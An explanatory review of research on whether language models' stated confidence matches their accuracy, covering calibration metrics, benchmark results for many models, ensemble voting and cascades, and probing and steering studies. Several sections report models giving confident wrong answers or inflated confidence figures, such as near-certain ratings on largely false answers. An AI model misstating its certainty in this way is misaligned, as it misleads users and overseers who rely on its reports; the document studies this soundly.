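# Whether language models' self-reported uncertainty is calibrated, and how it affects multi-model ensembles

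## What does it mean for a model's stated confidence to be calibrated?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that learns patterns from a vast body of text and answers questions by generating new text. Its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. One simple way to tell them apart is to ask the model for both an answer and how likely that answer is to be right. The model may state this likelihood as a number ("85%") or a phrase ("I'm fairly sure"). Either one is the model's stated confidence, which research papers often call verbalized confidence.

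A model's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model's answers are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) follows the statistician A. P. Dawid's 1982 definition, under which answers that a model gives at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated at 80% if it rains on eight of every ten days for which they announced an 80% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer given at 80% confidence can be right or wrong without proving the 80% mistaken.

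Calibration matters most in ensembles, which put the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and combine the replies into one answer. An ensemble can use stated confidence to decide which answer to give.

### Stated confidence and two other signals

A few extra lines in the prompt can get a model to state its confidence as a number. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asks for an answer letter and a whole number from 0 to 100. Its prompt explains that 50 means a coin flip and 25 means a random guess among the four options. Michael and colleagues instead ask for a probability on every option and rescale the figures if they do not add up to 1. Their format also records how the model distributes the remaining probability, such as whether a model that puts 60% on A puts the other 40%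 on B or spreads it over B, C and D.

Phrases are harder to score, because readers take them as ranges. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each of a set of hedged answers seemed to express. The average range was between 22 and 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Japanese readers also rated the most confident phrases lower than readers of the other six languages did. Converting "probably" into exactly 0.7 discards both the range and the differences between languages, so the paper represents each phrase as a probability distribution.

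Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking for it. A model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. For multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues take the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the position of the answer letter, divide each by their sum, and use the largest result as the confidence. The model doesn't have to generate anything beyond its answer, but many commercial providers do not release the probabilities.

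Confidence is also harder to measure in free text, because token probabilities apply to a wording rather than to the claim it expresses. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. The model divides its probability among these equivalent answers, so each can have a low probability even when the model is confident that the answer is Paris. Long answers also come out less probable than short ones, because each added token multiplies the total probability by a number no greater than one.

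The other indirect signal is agreement among repeated samples. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. If a researcher asks ten times and gets "B" seven times, the sampling-based confidence in B is 70%. This works with any model, but asking ten times takes ten times as much computation. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) points out the method's main weakness, which is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time and so receive a confidence of 100%.

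A model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and the agreement among its samples can differ for the same answer. In the reply "Answer: 42. Confidence: 80.", the 80 is itself generated text, and it need not equal the probability of the tokens in "42" or the share of samples that also give 42. Lin and colleagues add that stated confidence may be calibrated over many questions without representing the model's internal state on any particular one. Stated confidence suits ensembles of commercial models because eliciting it requires no access to the model's workings and almost no extra computation.

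### Calibration and discrimination

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if, for every value *p* that the model uses, answers given with confidence *p* are right with probability *p*. Lin and colleagues note that a model can meet this definition perfectly by attaching its own average accuracy to every answer, though its stated confidence is then useless for choosing between answers.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes a weather forecast for Independence Day in Seattle that uses only the records from past Fourths of July. This forecast is calibrated by construction, but it takes no account of this year's weather and often lacks sharpness, meaning that it spreads its probability widely.

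A model that states the same confidence for every answer has no discrimination, which is the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination depends only on how the confidence values rank the answers. A model that gives 52% on its right answers and 51% on its wrong ones discriminates perfectly, even if both numbers are far from its actual accuracy.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1.0 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

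The crudest measure of calibration is mean stated confidence minus accuracy. A positive difference is overconfidence, and a negative one is underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so a model whose stated confidence is 20 points too high on half its answers and 20 points too low on the other half scores zero.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents much of that cancelling by grouping the answers first. The researcher sorts them into bins by confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence inside each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each bin:

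$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *B* the number of bins and *n_b* the number of answers in bin *b*. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. Because the formula drops the sign, ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

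$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, as a small example makes clear.

### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get seven right. They differ only in their stated confidence, which the names below describe.

| Model | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
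|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-90 | 90% on every answer | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always-70 | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90-or-20 | 90% on right answers, 20% on wrong ones | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.019 | 1.0 |

All ten of Always-90's answers fall into one bin, where confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.70, so its ECE is 0.20. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum, and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. Seven right answers and three wrong ones add up to 2.50, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.25. The same steps give Always-70 an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21.

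The 90-or-20 model's answers fall into two bins. It stated 90% confidence in its seven right answers, where 100% would have been accurate, a gap of 0.10. It stated 20% confidence in its three wrong answers, where 0% would have been accurate, a gap of 0.20. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is 0.13. The Brier score is only 0.019 because each stated confidence is fairly close to the outcome.

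The 90-or-20 model is more useful than Always-70 for choosing which answers to trust, because its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones without error. Always-70 gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence can't separate them. Always-70 would still rank well ahead on ECE alone, because it is perfectly calibrated and 90-or-20 is not.

The difference follows from the meteorologist Allan Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, which Lin and colleagues use. The score equals a base-rate term, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a term for how well the model's confidence separates easy cases from hard ones. With seven right out of ten, the base-rate term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every model in the table. For Always-70, the other two terms are zero. Always-90 has a miscalibration penalty of 0.04. The 90-or-20 model has a penalty of 0.019, and its separation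 term of 0.21 cancels the base-rate term.

The two faults also differ in how easily an outsider can repair them. Recalibration uses questions with known answers to map each stated confidence to the accuracy observed at that level. It would change every 90 from Always-90 to 70, making it identical to Always-70. It would change 90-or-20's 90s to 100 and its 20s to 0, which is a perfect score on these ten questions. Recalibration can't help Always-70, because all ten answers have the same stated confidence and would therefore get the same correction.

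### Honest reports and the choice of bins

The Brier score has a property that ECE lacks: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually holds. Suppose that probability is *q* and she reports *p*. Her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule with this property strictly proper. When *q* is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 90% and 0.30 for a report of 100%.

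The squaring is essential because a penalty equal to the plain distance between report and outcome would reward exaggeration. Under that rule, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 if she reported 70%, but only 0.30 if she reported 100%.

Comparing models by Brier score still requires care, because the score measures how well each model forecasts its own correctness. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use 0.1875 as the baseline for their test, the expected score for guessing randomly among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. That is better than the 0.21 of Always-70, which is right nearly three times as often. The guesser scores better because its answers are more predictably wrong than Always-70's are right.

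ECE gives no comparable reason to report honestly on each question. A model whose chance of being right varies from 40% to 100% across questions can reach an ECE of zero by stating its average accuracy every time. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If all ten answers of the 90-or-20 model go into a single bin, mean confidence is 69% and accuracy is 70%, so ECE falls from 0.13 to 0.01 with the same answers and stated confidences.

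ECE also depends on the choice of bins in real data. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, computed ECE for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It was 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. With ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, it was 0.051. This is partly because the model's stated confidence clusters on a few round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, so most bins are nearly empty and a small shift in one boundary can move a large block of answers.

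There is no single correct number of bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains that with few bins, opposite errors cancel and bias the estimate, while with many, each bin holds so few answers that chance affects the result. More refined estimators do not fully solve the problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that no method can estimate this kind of error consistently from finite data without making assumptions. Two ECE figures are comparable only if the same binning produced both, and a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between studies may mean nothing. Michael and colleagues put answers given with exactly 100% confidence in a separate bin, so that claims of certainty do not mix with claims of 95%.

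### Where confidence enters an ensemble

The simplest ensemble asks one model the same question many times and returns the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. The model can also state its confidence in each answer, and the system can weight the answers by that confidence. If the model inflates every confidence by the same factor, the relative weights stay the same.

That protection disappears when different models answer independently and then vote. A plain majority vote ignores confidence, but a system can use confidence to weight the votes or only to break ties. For either use, a 90 from one model has to mean roughly the same as a 90 from another. If one model reports 90 when its record supports 70, it gets more influence than its accuracy justifies.

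In a debate, models read each other's answers before the system settles on one. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) studies the smallest version, in which two models answer separately with written reasoning, read each other's reasoning, and answer again. Confidence can determine whether a debate takes place at all, influence the exchange if each model sees the other's stated confidence, or determine which answers are kept. In this paper, a model's revised answer replaces its original one only if its confidence has risen by more than a set threshold. In a variant, when one model starts out far more confident than the other, only the more confident model presents its reasoning, and the other reconsiders.

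Like all these designs, they also need a confidence for the final answer, and any single participant's confidence leaves out the evidence from the others.

Another kind of ensemble gives all the candidate answers to a separate model, which writes the final answer. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), traces this approach to LLM-Blender, in which one component selects a subset of the candidates and a second composes a new answer from them. Stated confidence could help with the selection. It could also be passed to the writing model as part of the text, but then no formula determines how much weight a "90%" gets relative to a well-written explanation beside it.

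Chen and colleagues also describe cascades, which save money by trying models one after another, usually from small to large, and stopping as soon as confidence is high enough. If a small model is overconfident, the cascade stops too soon, without running the stronger model.

In each of these designs, a wrong confidence number can produce a wrong answer. Suppose Always-90 is paired with Always-70 and the higher confidence settles every disagreement. Always-90 wins each time, including when it is wrong and Always-70 is right, even though Always-70 is perfectly calibrated. If the 90-or-20 model replaces Always-90, the right answer has the higher number whenever exactly one of the two models is right. Errors can still occur with more voters: if two models give the right answer at 45% each and a third gives a wrong one at 95%, a majority vote returns the right answer, but a vote that adds up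 the percentages returns the wrong one, by 95 to 90.

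## How closely does stated confidence match actual error rates?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) and *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) reported that language models could express calibrated confidence under some conditions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues summarize both as evidence that calibration is possible with appropriate prompting. Tests of newer models have found anything from good calibration to uninformative confidence scores, sometimes from the same model on different tasks.

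### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

Confidence Bench contains 200 questions that are easy to answer with false certainty. Fifty describe physical scenes, such as someone putting a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom and then turning the mug upside down on a table. Fifty are calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option. Fifty ask for an exact word from a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a given chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The last fifty ask for things a model has practically no way of knowing, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The first author wrote all the questions by hand, and the team keeps them private so that models cannot learn the answers in training.

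Each of the 15 models answered the full set three times. Where a model refused or gave an unreadable reply, the researchers entered a random option at 25% confidence, because leaving those questions out would have favored the models that refused most often. Most refusals came from OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which often declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

The table shows three of the best models, the five worst, and the one human who took the test. The last column gives the Brier score each would have received by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as Always-70 did in the earlier example.

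| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
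| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Its Brier score matches Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, but Opus gave more wrong answers, so its confidence must have tracked correctness more closely. Opus improved on the score in the last column by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini. Opus also has the lower ECE, although the difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

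Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random-guess baseline of 0.1875. But two of them, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, beat the last column, so their confidence did carry useful information about which answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than its last column, so a user would do better to assume that every answer has a 55% chance of being right than to rely on its stated confidence. Nearly all of its stated confidence values were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy was almost the same in both groups.

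Four of the five worst models belong to older generations. The fifth, Flash-Lite, is recent but small, and within each generation of Claude and Gemini the larger model had the better Brier score. GPT-5's score also improved with more computation, from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. Its score at high effort was 0.121, too close to the standard setting's to rank the two, given how much scores varied between runs.

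The human baseline was a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer had a lower ECE than any model, and the two leading models beat the volunteer's Brier score by only 0.002. Results from one person cannot support a general claim about how people compare with models.

Models were also often underconfident on Confidence Bench. On the unknowable questions, they typically stated 25% confidence, the figure the prompt suggests for a pure guess, but the better models were right far more than 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. This suggests that the common description of language models as overconfident may hold only on some tests.

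### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before running their study, which limits the freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Their 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. This 9-point gap combines six question sets with very different results. The table shows the paper's figures for each set, averaged over the 11 models.

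| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false general knowledge | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| HaluEval | Judging an answer supplied by the researchers | 52% | 69% | +17 |
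| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |

An unweighted average of the six rows gives 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, so even the size of the overall gap depends on how much weight each set gets.

OpenAI's o3 solved 96.5% of the logic puzzles and stated an average confidence of 81.5%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, solved 33.7% of the same puzzles and stated an average confidence of 88.8%. An ensemble that chose the answer with the higher stated confidence would tend to choose Llama's. These figures cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers removed any that at least one model had failed to answer in a usable form, but the difference is too large to depend on a few puzzles.

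A single model's calibration also varies between datasets. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.06 on LifeEval and 0.45 on HaluEval. In HaluEval, the model receives a ready-made answer, presented as its own earlier reply, and only has to state its confidence in it. About half the answers are false, but Sonnet 4's average confidence across all of them was 96%. On the same answers, o3 averaged 54% and had an ECE of 0.02.

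The overall pattern is the hard-easy effect, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff studied in people in the 1970s. Overconfidence is greatest on hard tests and turns into underconfidence on easy ones. Ordinary question sets can't isolate this effect because their questions differ in much more than difficulty, as a logic puzzle and a science question do. Sorting questions by error rate would also be partly circular, since an unlucky miss makes the question look harder and the model look more overconfident.

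Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while holding everything else constant. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Guessing within 20 years is easy for an 80-year-old man, but guessing within one year is hard for anyone young.

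The researchers then compute the true probability from US Social Security life tables, which list for each sex and age *i* the chance *q_i* that a person who reaches that age dies at it. For someone who has reached age *a*, a guess of *g* with a margin of *r* years is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{i=\max(a,\,g-r)}^{g+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age *a* to age *i*, and multiplying it by *q_i* gives the chance of dying at age *i*. The sum adds these chances for every age inside the margin. Difficulty is one minus the highest *P* any guess could reach, so it doesn't depend on what the models do.

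With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the true chance was 92.0%. Their guesses were close to the best possible. A perfect guesser would average 56.8%, and 10 of the 11 models averaged between 53% and 55%. The large differences between models on this test are therefore almost entirely differences in confidence rather than knowledge.

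Reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Their stated confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94 against 0.48). The researchers fitted a line to each model's overconfidence as difficulty rises. A model that stated the same confidence for every question would have a slope of about 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, while DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053, which means its confidence fell almost as fast as its chance of being right.

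The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the chat group includes the oldest and smallest models in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chat model in the paper's grouping, had a slope of 0.192, in the same range as most of the reasoning models. Some models had also memorized the life tables. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judge found almost no sign of it in responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model with an ECE of 0.040.

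Michael and colleagues favor regression to the mean as the explanation for the effect as a whole, an explanation psychologists also apply to people. Stated confidence is a noisy measure of the chance of being right, and the noise keeps it closer to its own average than accuracy is. Between the hardest and easiest margins in LifeEval, accuracy rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46. A straight line through those two results crosses perfect calibration at an accuracy of about 66%. The same models, reporting confidence in the same way, would look overconfident on a harder test of this kind and underconfident on an easier one.

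Calling a model "overconfident" is incomplete without naming the test. Benchmark builders tend to choose hard questions because easy ones no longer separate strong models, and that choice alone pushes results toward overconfidence. Question difficulty also matters for ensembles. Stated confidence is most useful to an ensemble when its members disagree, but they disagree more often on hard questions, where stated confidence is most inflated.

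Difficulty doesn't fully explain overconfidence. On BoolQ, the models were right 82% of the time and still overconfident by 10 points, when the LifeEval line would predict slight underconfidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that a model may have no sign that it is missing a fact, and that training on human ratings may reward a confident tone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, although most models' predictions separated successes from failures better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

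### Numbers that carry no information

An inflated confidence rating can still be useful if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found ratings that did not meet this condition. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities and rate their confidence in each mark from 0 to 100. They checked these ratings on 153 of the assignments, which every model marked under 27 prompts, and then left the ratings out of the rest of the study.

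Each model's confidence ratings varied little. Claude gave 62 in 56% of its replies and averaged 60.1. Gemini averaged 87.9 and GPT averaged 76.5, and both stayed within a few points of their average most of the time. A useful confidence rating would fall as the gap between the model's mark and the human mark grew. Claude's ratings had no relation to the size of that gap, while Gemini's and GPT's were very slightly higher when the gap was larger (correlations of 0.05 and 0.11).

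Differences in the models' average stated confidence were equally uninformative about their accuracy. On the other 608 assignments, Claude's marks missed the human mark by an average of 7.4 points, and Gemini's and GPT's by 7.2. If an ensemble had weighted each mark by the model's average stated confidence, Gemini would have counted nearly one and a half times as much as Claude despite almost the same accuracy. Corsi and colleagues instead weighted the models by their measured error on assignments with known marks.

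Claude Opus 4.6 also tied for the best Brier score on Confidence Bench, where its confidence ranged over the whole scale and rose steadily with accuracy. The contrast with its essay marking is most likely due to the task. A multiple-choice question has one right option, so "80% sure" means an 80% chance of having picked it. A confidence of 62 in an essay mark could mean the chance of matching the human mark exactly, which the models did about 16% of the time, or of coming within three points, which they did about a third of the time. It might also not refer to any specific outcome. Human markers disagree with each other too, which limits how well any confidence rating could predict the gap between a model's mark and a human's.

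Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* also suggests that calibration depends on the task. It reports that chatbots were poorly calibrated when researchers asked them about future events, such as the winners of the coming Academy Awards, or about what a hand-drawn picture was meant to show. Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, expected no such problem with the population of London, which a chatbot can look up.

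Stated confidence can be uninformative even when questions have clear right answers. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from a Korean medical society, each with images and a short clinical note. Each model answered every case 20 times. The table compares the confidence stated in the first reply with the agreement among all 20 answers.

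| Model | Accuracy of first reply | ECE of first stated confidence | AUROC of first stated confidence | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 74% | 0.208 | 0.532 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.176 | 0.719 | 0.740 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 49% | 0.340 | 0.706 | 0.668 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.468 | 0.597 | 0.577 |

Gemini-3-Pro was the most accurate model, but its first stated confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Its ECE was much lower than Claude's, mainly because high confidence is closer to actual accuracy when a model is usually right. Recalibration would help Claude and GPT-5 more than Gemini, because their stated confidence does distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For all four models, the first stated confidence gave a worse Brier score than the model would have received by stating its own average accuracy every time.

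These figures are rough because they come from only 94 cases. The 95% interval for Gemini's AUROC runs from 0.44 to 0.63, so its stated confidence may still weakly predict whether an answer is correct. When Han and colleagues averaged each model's stated confidence over all the replies that gave its most common answer, Gemini's AUROC rose to 0.661, while GPT-5's fell to 0.659 and Claude's to 0.636. The three newer models' AUROCs were then nearly equal, so part of the difference between them in the first reply was probably due to chance.

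Han and colleagues also combined the two signals by multiplying the share of replies that chose an answer by the average confidence stated in those replies. An answer chosen in 12 of 20 replies with an average confidence of 80% therefore scores 48. The highest score for each case was the only measure that separated right from wrong answers better than chance for all four models, and it reached an AUROC of 0.826 for Gemini. It also had a lower ECE than stated confidence alone, partly because multiplying an inflated number by a share below one reduces it. The researchers devised the score after seeing these 94 cases, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

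### Newer models and understated ability

Most of these measurements come from models that their makers have since replaced. The 11 models that Michael and colleagues studied date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest Claude in both Confidence Bench and the marking study is Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, each with a system card that reports the company's pre-release tests.

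Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made slightly more false factual claims. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a similar pattern. When answering factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error.

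Declining to answer is a cruder signal than a percentage because it depends both on how well the model can judge its own uncertainty and on how sure it has to be before it answers. A developer can change that threshold without improving the model's judgment, and the result would look much like the change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. The two cards do show that false certainty persisted in the stronger models of 2026.

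Some models are underconfident instead. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, stock prices and Federal Reserve decisions. In a controlled set, GPT-5 gave the right value for 76% of the facts, where guessing would get about 27%, but it claimed to know only 38%. It was right about 61% of the facts it said it did not know. These figures imply that it was right about nearly all the facts it claimed to know, so its claims did identify facts it was more likely to get right, though they greatly understated how many it could get right.

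Nie asked models to label an answer as known or guessed, which differs from estimating how likely it is to be right. A model could reasonably label an answer a guess while assigning it a better than even chance of being correct. Some models also overstated their knowledge, continuing to label as known facts from up to seven quarters after their measured knowledge ended.

The most recent evidence concerns models' estimates of their overall ability. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, a December 2026 post presenting quick experimental results, Variengien (2026) asked models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although they belong to very different tiers of Anthropic's range. The models also couldn't identify their own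 version without the setup text that normally states it.

A model can misjudge its overall ability and still rank its answers well by how likely they are to be correct. But in an ensemble, a strong model and a weak one that rate themselves equally able have no basis for starting from different levels of confidence. Variengien also gave the models web access and let them write code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must have been released after that date. Variengien suggests that models may base their self-assessments more on text about earlier AI systems than on their own performance.

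## Where does the stated number come from, and can training correct it?

If a model's weights are public, researchers can record its internal computation before it states its confidence and check whether that computation contains a better estimate than the stated one. Most of these studies find that it does. Researchers still disagree about whether the internal estimate reflects whether an answer is true or only how strongly the model favors that answer.

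### Probes and steering

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at every layer. The final version determines the probabilities for the next token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular weighted combination of the numbers.

A linear probe tests whether activations contain a given piece of information. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used probes on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had a model answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of right answers. They also saved the activations *h* at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. They fitted weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* came as close as possible to the recorded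 share, and checked the fit on other questions.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy between questions, and a separate probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. If the model based its stated confidence on its internal estimate of accuracy, the two probes' weights should point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

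That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and perpendicular probes can still give correlated readings. So Miao and Ungar also deleted the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence. The accuracy probe kept between 72% and 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. The two signals were somewhat related, since their best-matched combinations correlated at up to 0.40.

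A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests whether the model uses it by changing the activations and observing the output. Miao and Ungar asked for the model's confidence on each question under 11 instructions, including "extremely uncertain" and no instruction. For each question, they subtracted the average activations when the model stated low confidence from the average when it stated high confidence, then averaged these differences over all questions. Adding a multiple of the result to the activations during generation changes the confidence the model states. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence was 49% without steering, 19% with a strong push downward and 88% with an equally strong push upward.

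The researchers then combined the probe with steering. The probe predicts the model's accuracy on a question, and a lookup curve built on separate questions gives the steering strength that produces that number on average. The table shows the effect on ECE for a set of math problems.

| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
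| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but their figures run from 3.4-fold for Qwen to 10.6-fold for Mistral. Their ECE compares average confidence with the share of right answers over 50 attempts at each question, so it isn't comparable with the single-answer figures from other studies. The steering also adds nothing beyond what the probe already supplied. They fitted the probe to known answers, so some of the gain could come from ordinary recalibration.

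In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test by fitting a probe on one set of trivia questions and using it unchanged on three others. They read the activations of two reasoning models between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer. On EntityQuestions, which asks for facts about people, places and works, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529, compared with 0.014 for the probe. Across both models and all the question sets, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated confidence. Recalibration on the original questions can't easily explain a gap that large on new ones.

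### When the number forms, and what it tracks

A model might work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it might do so while writing the answer and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt gave a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for confidence. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on a request that comes later.

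Those activations nevertheless affected the stated confidence. The researchers replaced them with activations from a different question, on which the model had stated much higher or lower confidence. The model's stated confidence moved toward that of the other question, although the original question and answer had not changed. The same swap one token later had no such effect.

They also cut the connections through which the model draws on earlier text. When they cut its access to the question and answer just before it stated its confidence, the number changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. Cutting its access to the line break changed the number in about 21%. The model probably assesses the answer as it finishes writing it, stores the assessment at the line break, and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. These effects are modest, so the number may also come from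 other processes. In Miao and Ungar's steering experiments, for instance, the models stated their confidence without answering, so they had no assessment of a finished answer to retrieve.

The stored assessment reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

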